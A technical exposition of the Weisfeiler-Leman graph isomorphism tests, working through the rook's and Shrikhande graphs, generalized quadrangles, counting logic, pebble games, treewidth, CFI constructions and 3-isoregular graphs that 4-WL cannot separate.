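After one round, 192 triples of the rook's graph have a colour that no triple of the Shrikhande graph has. The colour counts differ, so 3-FWL separates the two graphs.

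The same numbers give the count of four-vertex cliques, which are sets of four mutually adjacent vertices. A triangle and a common neighbour of its three vertices form such a clique, and each clique contains four triangles. The rook's graph therefore has 32 × 1 / 4 = 8 such cliques, its four rows and four columns, and the Shrikhande graph has none.

4-WL, the oblivious test of equal power, separates this pair even earlier. Its starting colours already record all the edges among four vertices, so 8 × 24 = 192 ordered quadruples in the rook's graph start with a colour missing from the Shrikhande graph.

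### Two kinds of non-adjacent pair

3-FWL also detects that the Shrikhande graph has two kinds of non-adjacent pairs, while the rook's graph has only one. In the Shrikhande graph, the common neighbours of (0, 0) and (2, 1) are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are adjacent. The common neighbours of (0, 0) and (2, 0) are (1, 0) and (3, 0), which are not adjacent.

This difference follows from the difference in cliques. Four vertices with all possible edges except one contain an adjacent pair whose two common neighbours are non-adjacent, and a non-adjacent pair whose two common neighbours are adjacent. In the Shrikhande graph, the two common neighbours of an edge are never adjacent, because the graph has no four-vertex clique. Each of the 48 edges therefore gives one such set of four vertices, and each set contains one non-adjacent pair. No non-adjacent pair occurs in two sets, because it has only two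 common neighbours. So 48 of the 72 non-adjacent pairs have adjacent common neighbours and 24 do not. In the rook's graph, the two common neighbours of an edge are always adjacent, so no such set exists, and all 72 non-adjacent pairs have non-adjacent common neighbours.

3-FWL needs two rounds to pass this information to the pairs. In the first round, for each non-adjacent pair u and v with a common neighbour x, it counts the vertices adjacent to all three. The count is one if the other common neighbour of u and v is adjacent to x, and zero otherwise. Each graph has 144 three-vertex sets with exactly two edges. In the Shrikhande graph, 96 of them have count one and 48 have count zero, while in the rook's graph all 144 have count zero.

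The pair (u, v) appears in the test as the triple (u, v, v). In the second round, this triple collects the new colours of the triples (u, v, x), so the non-adjacent pairs of the Shrikhande graph split into two colours. Later rounds do not split them again because, as Fuhlbrück and colleagues note, the graph's symmetries map any ordered non-adjacent pair to any other of the same kind.

The two kinds of pair also differ in the number of six-vertex paths that have one vertex of the pair in second place and the other in fifth. Fuhlbrück and colleagues count 246 such paths when the common neighbours are adjacent and 244 when they are not. If the pair forms the ends of the path instead, the number is 180 for both kinds, and also for every non-adjacent pair of the rook's graph.

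### Generalized quadrangles

3-FWL separates the running pair because the graphs have different numbers of cliques. It can also separate graphs with the same numbers of cliques, such as some of the strongly regular graphs with parameters srg(40, 12, 2, 4). In *The Strongly Regular (40, 12, 2, 4) Graphs*, Spence (2000) established by computer search that exactly 28 graphs have these parameters.

As in the running pair, λ = 2, so the neighbourhood of each vertex consists of separate cycles. Spence lists five possibilities: a 12-cycle, a 9-cycle with a triangle, two 6-cycles, a 6-cycle with two triangles, and four triangles. Each triangle in the neighbourhood forms a four-vertex clique with the central vertex, so a vertex lies in at most four such cliques, and the whole graph has at most 40 × 4 / 4 = 40. One of the 28 graphs has none, and 3-FWL separates it from the other 27 in one round, as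 it does with the running pair.

The graphs that reach the maximum of 40 cliques come from geometry. A generalized quadrangle of order (s, t) is a set of points and lines with these properties:

- Every line contains s + 1 points, and every point lies on t + 1 lines.
- Two points lie together on at most one line.
- If a point P is not on a line L, exactly one point of L lies on a common line with P.

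The last property rules out triangles made of three different lines. The point graph of a quadrangle has the points as its vertices, and two points are adjacent when some line contains both. For example, the 4×4 rook's graph is the point graph of a generalized quadrangle of order (3, 1), whose points are the cells and whose lines are the rows and columns.

Every point graph with s and t of at least 1 is strongly regular, with the parameters that van Dam and Guo (2026), in *Pseudo-geometric strongly regular graphs with a regular point*, give as

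n = (s + 1)(st + 1), d = s(t + 1), λ = s − 1, μ = t + 1.

The only common neighbours of two points on a line are the other s − 1 points of that line, because a point off the line is adjacent to only one point on it. If P and Q are not adjacent, each of the t + 1 lines through P contains exactly one point adjacent to Q, so P and Q have t + 1 common neighbours. Order (3, 1) gives srg(16, 6, 2, 2), and order (3, 3) gives srg(40, 12, 2, 4).

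There are two generalized quadrangles of order (3, 3), W(3) and Q(4, 3). Both can be described briefly using vectors with entries 0, 1 and −1, where arithmetic is modulo 3 and each vector is identified with its negative.

The points of W(3) are the non-zero vectors with four entries modulo 3, where v and −v count as the same point, which gives 40 points. Two distinct points u and v are adjacent when u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + u₃v₄ − u₄v₃ = 0 modulo 3.

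The points of Q(4, 3) are the vectors with five entries whose squares add up to 0. The square of a non-zero entry is 1, so the points are the vectors with exactly three non-zero entries. There are ten ways to place those entries and four choices of sign for each placement, so there are again 40 points. Two points are adjacent when their inner product u₁v₁ + … + u₅v₅ is 0.

Each of these quadrangles turns into the other when points and lines exchange roles, as Bartoli, Héger and colleagues (2017) recall in *On the metric dimension of affine planes, biaffine planes and generalized quadrangles*. This is why the two quadrangles have equally many symmetries even though their point graphs are not isomorphic.

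The point graphs also match a pair that Castrillo Velilla found by computer. His method, which deletes one vertex at a time, separated every pair among the 28 graphs except this one. Both graphs have 51,840 symmetries, which can move any vertex to any other. Their largest sets of mutually non-adjacent vertices have 10 and 7 vertices, as in Q(4, 3) and W(3) respectively. In Q(4, 3), the ten vectors with three entries equal to 1 and the rest 0 form such a set, because any two of them share one or two non-zero positions and so have inner product 1 or 2. Castrillo Velilla also ran the Weisfeiler-Leman tests on the pair and found that 3-FWL separates the two graphs but 3-WL does not.

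### Separating the two quadrangles

Counting cliques does not distinguish W(3) from Q(4, 3). Each point graph has 160 triangles, and the only common neighbour of a triangle's vertices is the fourth point of their line, so both graphs have 40 four-vertex cliques. Counting edges among the four common neighbours of a non-adjacent pair does not help either, because there are none in either graph. *Strongly regular graphs with the 7-vertex condition* (2014) notes that the point graph of a quadrangle never contains four vertices with all edges but one, which is what two adjacent common neighbours would form with the pair.

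The difference appears in triads, which are sets of three mutually non-adjacent points. A common neighbour of all three is a centre of the triad. In W(3), the centres are the solutions of three linear equations in four unknowns, one for each point of the triad. Three such equations always have a non-zero solution. If they are independent, the solution is unique up to sign and the triad has one centre. If one equation follows from the other two, the solutions form a two-dimensional space, which contains eight non-zero vectors and therefore four points. The equations cannot depend on each other any further, because the three points are different. Every triad of W(3) thus has one or four centres, and both cases occur:

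- (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) have four centres, the points whose first two entries are 0.
- (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) have one centre, (0, 0, 1, 0).

Bartoli and colleagues use the same argument in geometric form, with three planes that meet in a point or a line.

In Q(4, 3), a centre must satisfy three linear equations in five unknowns, and its squares must also add up to 0. The linear equations leave four candidate points. Bartoli and colleagues state that for odd q every triad of Q(4, q), the corresponding quadrangle of order (q, q), has either no centre or two. For q = 3, these triads show both cases:

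- (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) have no centre. The linear equations make the last three entries equal, so their squares add up to 0 modulo 3. The squares of the first two must then also add up to 0, which forces every entry to be 0.
- (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) have two centres, (1, −1, 0, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1, 1, 0).

Both point graphs have 3,240 triads. They also have the same total number of centres, counting each centre once for every triad it is a centre of. The neighbours of a point form four separate triangles, and a triad among them takes one vertex from each of three triangles. That gives 4 × 27 = 108 triads per point, so the total over all 40 points is 4,320. In W(3), each triad has either one or four centres. The total exceeds the number of triads by 1,080, and each triad with four centres contributes three to that excess, so there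 are 1,080 / 3 = 360 of them. In Q(4, 3), each triad has either no centres or two, so 2,160 triads have two.

The complete first round of 3-FWL on sets of three different vertices is then as follows.

| Edges among the three vertices | Number of sets in each graph | Common neighbours in W(3) | Common neighbours in Q(4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| two | 2,160 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 4,320 | 1 | 1 |
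| none | 3,240 | 1 for 2,880 sets, 4 for 360 | 0 for 1,080 sets, 2 for 2,160 |

The first three rows agree for any two quadrangles of the same order. In the last row, the two graphs have no value in common, so after one round no triad of W(3) has the same colour as a triad of Q(4, 3). This hand calculation confirms that 3-FWL separates the two point graphs.

4-WL also needs a round of refinement to separate these graphs, whereas its starting colours are enough for the running pair. The starting colours count sets of four vertices by the pattern of edges within each set. Both graphs have 4,320 sets made up of a triad and one of its centres. Only the first round records how many centres each triad has.

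Colouring triples does not separate quadrangles of every order. It cannot separate the point graphs of two quadrangles with the same order (s, s²), because every triad in them has exactly s + 1 centres.

### What triples cost

3-FWL stores one colour for each of the n³ ordered triples. In each round, it goes through all n choices of x for every triple, which makes n⁴ substitutions, and looks up three colours for each substitution. Castrillo Velilla points out that the standard implementation does not need less computation for graphs with few edges, because it goes through all triples whether or not their vertices are adjacent.

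The table compares the tests on a graph with 25 vertices, the size of the graphs in SR25, and on one with 1,000.

| Test | Colours stored, n = 25 | Substitutions per round, n = 25 | Colours stored, n = 1,000 | Substitutions per round, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-FWL | 625 | 15,625 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 3-WL | 15,625 | 390,625 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 3-FWL | 15,625 | 390,625 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
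| 4-WL | 390,625 | 9,765,625 | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

3-WL and 3-FWL use the same amount of memory and time, but only 3-FWL separates the two pairs above. 4-WL uses n times as much of both.

All four tests are easy to run on 25 vertices. On 1,000 vertices, at four bytes per colour, 3-FWL needs 4 gigabytes of memory and 4-WL needs 4 terabytes. A computer that makes a billion substitutions per second would take about 17 minutes for one round of 3-FWL and more than 11 days for one round of 4-WL. A neural network built on the same scheme needs more memory because it stores a vector for each triple instead of a colour. If each vector holds 64 four-byte numbers, one layer needs 256 gigabytes for 1,000 vertices.

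Colouring unordered sets of vertices instead of ordered tuples reduces the storage. *Scalable Message-Passing Quantum Graph Neural Networks in the Weisfeiler-Leman Hierarchy* (Raj, Coyle and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind. Each set of j vertices starts with a colour for the subgraph it induces, and each round collects the colours of all sets that differ from it in one vertex. With j = 4, the eight cliques of the rook's graph appear in the starting colours, as they do in 4-WL. A graph with 25 vertices has 12,650 sets of four vertices, compared with 390,625 ordered quadruples. But a graph with 1,000 vertices has about 41 billion such sets, 41 times the number of colours that 3-FWL stores.

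## What each level of the hierarchy guarantees

The tests on vertices, pairs and triples are the first three cases of one rule. For any k, k-FWL colours ordered k-tuples of vertices. A tuple v = (v₁, …, v_k) starts with its atomic type, which records which of its entries are equal and which are adjacent. The update, as Grohe and Neuen state it, is

cₜ₊₁(v) = HASH( cₜ(v), {{ ( atp(v, w), cₜ(v[w/1]), …, cₜ(v[w/k]) ) : w any vertex }} ).

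Here v[w/i] is the tuple v with its i-th entry replaced by w, and atp(v, w) is the atomic type of v with w added at the end. Including atp(v, w) matters only for k = 1, where the rule would otherwise ignore edges. For k ≥ 2, the substituted tuples already show how w relates to every entry of v, so the updates for pairs and triples could omit atp(v, w).

Level n − 1 identifies every graph with n ≥ 2 vertices, but it is hard to see from the rule alone which differences a lower level detects. Three other exact descriptions of a level's power make this clearer.

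### Counting logic

Counting logic describes graphs by formulas. The basic formulas are x = y and E(x, y), which means that x and y are adjacent. Larger ones use "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers ∃^{≥p}x, which mean "there are at least p vertices x such that". The fragment C^m contains the formulas with at most m different variables, but a formula may use the same variable several times. Grohe gives distance as an example. Let δ₁(x, y) mean that x and y are equal or adjacent. Then

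δ₂(x, y) = ∃z( δ₁(x, z) and δ₁(z, y) ), δ₄(x, y) = ∃z( δ₂(x, z) and δ₂(z, y) ),

and so on. Inside δ₂(x, z) the variable y is free for reuse as the midpoint, so three variables are enough for any distance.

Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved that k-FWL fails to separate two graphs exactly when the graphs satisfy the same sentences of C^{k+1}. The sentence "there are four mutually adjacent vertices" separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. The sentence "there are three mutually non-adjacent vertices with at least four common neighbours" is true for the quadrangle W(3) but not for Q(4, 3). Both sentences need four variables, and no sentence with three variables separates either pair.

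The extra variable corresponds to the vertex w in the update. Suppose that x₁, …, x_k stand for the entries of a tuple and a formula begins "there are at least p vertices x_{k+1} such that". The rest of the formula combines atomic statements about all k + 1 vertices with smaller formulas that begin with their own quantifiers. Each smaller formula quantifies one of the variables again, so its truth depends only on the other k vertices. These form the original tuple or one of the tuples v[w/i], whose colours the update collects. By induction, the colour of a tuple after t rounds determines the truth of every formula of C^{k+1} about that tuple with at most t nested quantifiers. Conversely, a formula can describe each colour by stating how many vertices w produce each combination of earlier colours.

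### The pebble game

The second description is a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, on two graphs G and H with equally many vertices. *Decomposition Profiles and Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension for Graphs of Bounded Rank Width* (Kalampakas, 2026) gives the players m pairs of pebbles. In each round, Spoiler either removes a pair from the graphs or asks for a new one. If Spoiler asks for one, Duplicator announces a one-to-one matching of all vertices of G with all vertices of H. Spoiler then places one pebble on any vertex of G, and the other goes on the matching vertex of H. Spoiler wins as soon as two pebbled vertices are equal in one graph but their partners in the other are not, or are adjacent in one graph but their partners in the other are not. Duplicator wins if this never happens.

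Duplicator has a winning strategy with k + 1 pairs exactly when k-FWL does not separate the graphs. With k pairs in place, Duplicator needs a matching that sends each w to a vertex w′ whose substituted tuples have the same colours. Such a matching exists exactly when the two multisets in the update are equal.

Duplicator wins with three pairs of pebbles on two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. Suppose two pairs are in place and the pebbled vertices are adjacent in both graphs. The parameters determine how many other vertices are adjacent to both pebbled vertices, to only one, or to neither, so Duplicator can match each kind with the same kind. Spoiler must remove a pair before placing another pebble. The two pebbled vertices left in one graph are related in the same way as the two left in the other, so Duplicator can keep answering this way forever.

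With four pebble pairs, Spoiler wins on the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph by pebbling the four cells of one row of the rook's graph. These cells are mutually adjacent, so Duplicator would have to answer with four mutually adjacent vertices of the Shrikhande graph, but it has no such set.

### Homomorphism counts and treewidth

A homomorphism from a pattern graph F to a graph G maps the vertices of F to vertices of G so that every edge goes to an edge. It may send several vertices of F to the same vertex. Lovász proved that two graphs are isomorphic exactly when they have equally many homomorphisms from every pattern. k-FWL compares only the counts for patterns of treewidth at most k.

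Treewidth is defined using tree decompositions. A tree decomposition of a graph F places its vertices in overlapping sets, called bags, and arranges the bags as the nodes of a tree. Both ends of every edge must lie together in some bag, and the bags that contain any one vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of F is the smallest width possible. A tree has treewidth 1, because each edge can be a bag. A cycle has treewidth 2. The complete graph on four vertices has treewidth 3, because some bag must contain all four.

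k-FWL fails to separate two graphs exactly when every pattern graph of treewidth at most k has the same number of homomorphisms to each. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (Aivasiliotis, Roth and colleagues, 2026) credits this theorem to Dvořák and, independently, to Dell, Grohe and Rattan.

One direction follows from counting the homomorphisms bag by bag, starting at the leaves of the tree. Neighbouring bags share at most k vertices. Once the images of these vertices in G are fixed, the number of ways to map the part of F beyond them depends only on the colour of the image tuple. The next bag adds another vertex, and the update records how often each combination of colours occurs as that vertex ranges over G. The other direction starts from a sentence of C^{k+1} that is true in only one of the graphs. Its nested quantifiers unfold into patterns with one bag of at most k +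 1 variables for each quantifier, and at least one of these patterns must have different counts in the two graphs.

For k = 1, the patterns are trees and forests. A tree with m edges has n·dᵐ homomorphisms to any d-regular graph with n vertices, which is another proof that colour refinement fails on regular graphs. The triangle, which has treewidth 2, has 12 homomorphisms to two separate triangles and none to the 6-cycle.

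The strongly regular case is similar, one level higher. The four-vertex clique has treewidth 3, so 3-FWL can count it but 2-FWL cannot. Removing one edge from the clique lowers the treewidth to 2, so strongly regular graphs with the same parameters must contain the same number of copies of the resulting graph. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph each contain 48, including copies that lie inside cliques.

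### What co-parametric graphs must share

Cycles have treewidth 2, and the homomorphisms from a cycle of s vertices to G are the closed walks of s steps in G. The number of these walks is the sum of the s-th powers of G's eigenvalues, so the equal eigenvalues of co-parametric graphs are a special case of the treewidth theorem. Counting actual cycles is harder because a closed walk may visit the same vertex twice. To correct for this, we subtract the maps that merge vertices of the pattern, and each merged pattern is a new pattern with its own treewidth. 2-FWL therefore determines the number of copies of F in a graph if F and every graph obtained by merging its non-adjacent vertices have treewidth at most 2.

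Fuhlbrück and colleagues used this to find several regularities that the definition of a strongly regular graph does not mention:

- For paths on up to 7 vertices, the number of paths between two vertices depends only on the parameters and on whether the two are adjacent.
- The number of 7-cycles through a vertex is the same for every vertex, and the number through an edge is the same for every edge.
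- For cycles on up to 5 vertices, the number of cycles that contain two given vertices depends only on the parameters and on whether the two are adjacent.

In both the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, 156 six-vertex paths join any two adjacent vertices and 180 join any two non-adjacent ones. Each graph has 48 adjacent and 72 non-adjacent pairs, so it contains 48 × 156 + 72 × 180 = 20,448 six-vertex paths.

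The limit is 7 because a cycle needs at least eight vertices to fold onto the four-vertex clique, which means walking along all six of the clique's edges and returning to the start. Each vertex of the clique has three edges, but a closed walk uses an even number of edges at every vertex, counting repetitions. The walk must therefore repeat at least two edges, which brings it to eight steps. No other graph of treewidth 3 is small enough for a closed walk of seven steps to cover. A path on s vertices with fixed endpoints has the same limit as a cycle on s vertices, because the endpoints must share a bag, as they would if an edge joined them.

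The two graphs in the running pair have different numbers of 8-cycles. There are 22 ways to merge the vertices of an 8-cycle in pairs to form a four-vertex clique, and these are the only merged patterns of treewidth 3. The clique has 192 homomorphisms to the rook's graph and none to the Shrikhande graph. Each 8-cycle corresponds to 16 maps, one for each starting point and direction. The rook's graph therefore has 22 × 192 / 16 = 264 more 8-cycles than the Shrikhande graph.

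The position of the fixed vertices also matters. In a six-vertex path whose second and fifth vertices are fixed, merging the first vertex with the fourth and the sixth with the third forces four vertices into one bag. This is why the number of such paths differs between the two kinds of non-adjacent pair in the Shrikhande graph.

Graphs that 2-FWL cannot separate also have the same number of spanning trees, which are trees that use edges of the graph and reach every vertex. By Kirchhoff's theorem, this number is the product of the non-zero Laplacian eigenvalues divided by the number of vertices. For both 16-vertex graphs, it is 4⁶ × 8⁹ / 16 = 2³⁵, or about 34 billion.

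### What the first three levels identify

A level identifies a graph if it distinguishes the graph from every non-isomorphic graph. Grohe and Neuen collect the main results. Colour refinement identifies all forests and almost all graphs, meaning that the share of n-vertex graphs it identifies approaches 1 as n grows. 2-FWL identifies almost all d-regular graphs and every interval graph (a graph whose vertices are intervals on a line, with two adjacent when they overlap). The result on regular graphs is consistent with 2-FWL's failures on strongly regular graphs, which are a vanishing share of regular graphs.

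Kiefer, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer proved that 3-FWL identifies every planar graph, meaning every graph that can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges. Level 1 does not, since it cannot distinguish the 6-cycle from two triangles, and both are planar. Level 3 also identifies some circulant graphs, which are highly symmetric. Their vertices are the numbers 0 to n − 1, and whether two vertices are adjacent depends only on their difference modulo n. When n is a power of a prime, level 3 identifies every circulant graph, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *A Lower Bound for the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Circulant Graphs*.

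For other classes, the level required depends on how complicated the graphs are. k-FWL identifies every graph of treewidth k, and some graphs of treewidth k need at least about half that level. Rank width is a similar measure that stays small for many dense graphs. For example, a complete graph on n vertices has treewidth n − 1 but rank width 1. Grohe and Neuen showed that level 3k + 4 identifies all graphs of rank width k. Levet, Rombach and Sieger lowered this to 3k + 3, and Kalampakas to 3k + 1.

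| Level | Graphs it identifies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1-FWL | all forests, almost all graphs | Grohe and Neuen |
| 2-FWL | almost all d-regular graphs, all interval graphs | Grohe and Neuen |
| 3-FWL | all planar graphs | Grohe and Neuen |
| 3-FWL | circulant graphs on a prime-power number of vertices | Wu and colleagues |
| k-FWL | graphs of treewidth at most k | Grohe and Neuen |
| (3k + 1)-FWL | graphs of rank width at most k, for k ≥ 1 | Kalampakas |

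### Why no fixed level is enough for all graphs

For every k, Cai, Fürer and Immerman constructed two non-isomorphic graphs that k-FWL cannot tell apart. The construction works even when every vertex has just three neighbours and the number of vertices grows only in proportion to k.

The construction starts from a connected base graph in which every vertex has three neighbours. It replaces each base vertex with a gadget of ten vertices, built by taking a complete graph on four vertices, called corners, and placing a new vertex in the middle of each of its six edges. The midpoints of opposite edges, which share no corner, form a pair. This gives three pairs, one for each edge at the base vertex. For every base edge, two new edges connect its pair in one gadget to its pair in the other.

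We can draw these two edges in two ways. To tell them apart, we choose one corner in each gadget and call the three midpoints next to it inner and the other three outer, so every pair has one inner and one outer midpoint. A connection is straight if its edges join inner to inner and outer to outer, and crossed if they join inner to outer. All connections are straight in the first graph, and exactly one is crossed in the second.

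Every gadget has symmetries that swap the inner and outer midpoints of two pairs and fix the third. Applying one straightens a crossing on one side of the gadget and creates a crossing on another. Repeating this can move a crossing through the whole base graph, and two crossings that meet can cancel. But no gadget symmetry swaps an odd number of pairs, so a single crossing never disappears. Any isomorphism must map gadgets to gadgets, since 6-cycles occur only inside them. It therefore cannot remove the crossing, and the two graphs are not isomorphic.

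With the complete graph on four vertices as the base, each of the two graphs has 40 vertices. One way to tell them apart is to check all four gadgets together for a choice of one corner per gadget such that, between any two gadgets, the midpoints next to the chosen corners are joined. The straight graph has eight such choices, but the crossed graph has none, because each corner is next to an even number of outer midpoints and the crossed connection would make the total odd.

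In the pebble game, Duplicator keeps a map between the graphs that is correct everywhere except at one unpebbled gadget. When Spoiler is about to pebble that gadget, Duplicator moves the error elsewhere along a path of unpebbled gadgets. Spoiler wins only by trapping the error, and the number of pebbles this takes depends on the treewidth of the base graph. If that treewidth is greater than k, the k + 1 pebbles of k-FWL are too few. The complete graph on four vertices has treewidth 3, so 2-FWL cannot separate the two 40-vertex graphs built from it. Some base graphs with three neighbours per vertex have treewidth that grows in proportion to their size, so for every fixed k they give pairs of graphs that k-FWL cannot separate.

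2-FWL fails on the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs for a different reason than on co-parametric strongly regular graphs, whose vertex pairs are so uniform that the starting colours never split. On the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs, 2-FWL does refine the colours, for example by separating corners, which lie on three 6-cycles, from midpoints, which lie on two. But the resulting colours are the same in both graphs, which differ only in whether the number of crossings is odd or even, and this cannot be detected from any small part of either graph. In the running pair, by contrast, a single set of four vertices is enough to show the difference.

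Graphs that need a high level of the hierarchy are not necessarily hard to compare by other means. Grohe and Neuen point out that isomorphism of graphs with three neighbours per vertex can be decided in polynomial time. A Weisfeiler-Leman variant called DeepWL also separates the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs in polynomial time, by colouring only selected long tuples.

More recent results show the same obstacle in other classes of graphs. Wu and colleagues built circulant graphs that need a level of at least c√(log n) for infinitely many n, where c is a positive constant, so the required level is unbounded even for graphs with symmetries that can move any vertex to any other. *Weisfeiler-Leman Is Incomplete on Simple Spectrum Graphs, so Canonicalize Them* (2026) proves that every level also fails on some graphs whose eigenvalues are all different, although an algorithm can compare such graphs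 in cubic time. By contrast, connected strongly regular graphs have only three different eigenvalues.

### Rounds and running time

Each round before the last splits at least one colour, so k-FWL stops after at most nᵏ − 1 rounds. For colour refinement, some graphs need n − 1 rounds. For 2-FWL, the best upper bound was of order n log n until *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds* (Döring and Neuen, 2026) lowered it to 5(n − 1). Fürer had already found graphs that need a number of rounds proportional to n, so only the constant can still improve. For 40 vertices, the new bound is 195 rounds, compared with 1,599 from n² − 1.

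Their proof represents each colour of pairs by a matrix with a 1 for every pair of that colour. The linear combinations of these matrices form a space that grows in every round and contains all products of two matrices from the round before. Döring and Neuen show that such a sequence of spaces can grow at most 5(n − 1) times. For a strongly regular graph, the space does not grow, because I, A and B already span it. The number of rounds corresponds to the number of nested quantifiers in logic, so any property of n-vertex graphs expressible with three variables needs at most 5(n − 1) nested quantifiers.

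For k ≥ 3, fixing the first k − 2 entries of each tuple and treating the last two as a pair gives about n^{k−2} colourings of pairs. Each colouring can split a number of times proportional to n, so for fixed k the number of rounds is at most of order n^{k−1}. Grohe, Lichter and colleagues (2025) obtained the best lower bound, of order n^{k/2}, by shrinking Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs in *Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements*. For 3-FWL, the worst case thus lies between n^{1.5} and n² rounds, up to constants, although one round is enough for the running pair and for the two quadrangles.

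A good implementation, which avoids recomputing every colour in every round, runs in O(n^{k+1} log n) time, according to Wu and colleagues. Grohe and Neuen, as well as Aivasiliotis and colleagues, give O(nᵏ log n), but that exponent is one too small. For k = 1 it would give n log n, which is less than the time needed to read all the edges of a dense graph.

Bounds on rounds apply only to algorithms that refine colours round by round, and a faster method might decide in another way whether k-FWL separates two graphs. *Unconditional time lower bounds for Weisfeiler–Leman equivalence* (OpenAI, September 2026) addresses this possibility by proving lower bounds on the time needed for that decision, without relying on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The paper is part of OpenAI's mathematics release, which contains 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated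 math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists one of these groups as "The computational complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement". Aivasiliotis and colleagues think the lower bound suggests that an exponent growing linearly with k may also be unavoidable for their own extension of the tests from graphs to relations among more than two elements.

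## Strongly regular graphs that 4-WL cannot separate

Machine-learning papers often state that strongly regular graphs need 4-WL. For example, Yang and Huang (2024) write in *Theoretical Insights into Line Graph Transformation on Graph Learning* that distinguishing non-isomorphic ones requires a test or network with the power of 4-WL. They credit this claim to Bouritsas and colleagues' *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting*. But the proof in that paper shows only that 2-FWL, which has the same power as 3-WL, cannot separate strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, and it does not establish that 4-WL can.

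No level below 4-WL can separate two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, but 4-WL does not always succeed either. Experiments on small graphs can wrongly suggest that it does. Yang and Huang ran 4-WL on 70 pairs of strongly regular graphs from BREC, a test set of 400 pairs of hard graphs, and it separated all 70. It fails on the two pairs below, which have 256 and 756 vertices.

### When colouring triples gains nothing

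A graph is k-isoregular if the number of common neighbours of any set of at most k vertices depends only on the subgraph that the set induces. The 1-isoregular graphs are the regular graphs, and the 2-isoregular graphs are the strongly regular ones. A 3-isoregular graph has four more constants, which give the number of common neighbours of three vertices with three, two, one or no edges among them.

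For the 4×4 rook's graph, these constants are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The Shrikhande graph is not 3-isoregular because three of its vertices with two edges among them can have either one common neighbour or none (Kutnar, Marušič and Miklavič, *On 3-Isoregularity of Multicirculants*, 2025).

On a 3-isoregular graph, the starting colours of 3-FWL are stable. In any strongly regular graph, the first round adds only one new number to a triple of different vertices, which is the number of vertices adjacent to all three. The other counts follow by subtraction. On a 3-isoregular graph, this number depends only on the edges among the three vertices, so triples with the same starting colour collect the same colours. A triple with a repeated entry has at most two different vertices, so the counts for 2-FWL apply to it.

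If two 3-isoregular graphs have the same parameters and the same four constants, the induction used for pairs shows that each type of triple has the same colour in both graphs after every round. The parameters also fix the number of triples of each type. 3-FWL therefore cannot separate the graphs, and neither can 4-WL. More generally, as Douglas (2011) points out in *The Weisfeiler-Lehman Method and Graph Isomorphism Testing*, k-FWL cannot split the vertices of a k-isoregular graph.

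### A pair with 256 vertices

Two such graphs, G and H, are simple enough to write down and check by hand. In both, each vertex is a pair (x, y) of four-bit strings, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 vertices. Bits add modulo 2, and a·b stands for a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄. Two vertices are adjacent in G when their bitwise sum (a, b) satisfies a·b = 1. H uses the same rule unless b = 1111, in which case the vertices are adjacent when a·b = 0.

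In both graphs, each of the 15 non-zero strings b can be paired with eight strings a, so every vertex has 120 neighbours. To count common neighbours, let s(x, u) be −1 if x and u are adjacent and 1 otherwise. Over all x, s(x, u) adds up to 136 − 120 = 16. For any two different vertices u and v, the products s(x, u)s(x, v) add up to 0. So u and v have (256 − 2 × 16 + 0) / 4 = 56 common neighbours, and both graphs are srg(256, 120, 56, 56).

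Let u, v and w be three different vertices. If we fix the second half of x and let the first half vary, the 16 products s(x, u)s(x, v)s(x, w) sum to zero unless the second half of x equals the sum of the second halves of u, v and w. In that case, every product equals s(u, v)s(u, w)s(v, w). This also holds in H, because the second halves of x and u then have the same sum as those of v and w, and likewise for the other two pairings, so the exception for 1111 changes both sides equally.

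The total is 16 if the three vertices have an even number of edges among them and −16 if the number is odd. The three vertices therefore have (256 − 3 × 16 ∓ 16) / 8 common neighbours, which is 24 for an even number of edges and 28 for an odd number. Both graphs are 3-isoregular with the same four constants, 28, 24, 28 and 24, so 4-WL cannot separate them.

G and H are nevertheless not isomorphic. The four vertices with first half 0000 and second halves 0000, 1000, 0100 and 1100 are mutually non-adjacent in both graphs, and they have 24 common neighbours in G but 16 in H. Any four mutually non-adjacent vertices of G have either 8 or 24 common neighbours, so no isomorphism can exist. The folklore test on quadruples, 4-FWL, separates the graphs in its first round, because that round counts the common neighbours of four vertices. In the machine-learning numbering, this pair needs 5-WL.

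### Generalized quadrangles of order (q, q²)

The point graphs of generalized quadrangles of order (q, q²) provide an infinite family of further examples. 3-FWL could separate the smaller quadrangles W(3) and Q(4, 3) because the number of centres varied between triads, but in a quadrangle of order (q, q²) every triad has the same number of centres. For q = 5, the point graph is an srg(756, 130, 4, 26), and its constants are as follows.

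| Edges among the three vertices | Common neighbours | For q = 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | q − 2 | 3 | the other points of their line |
| two | 0 | 0 | a common neighbour would give four vertices with all edges but one |
| one | 1 | 1 | the third point is adjacent to one point of the line through the other two |
| none | q + 1 | 6 | the count below |

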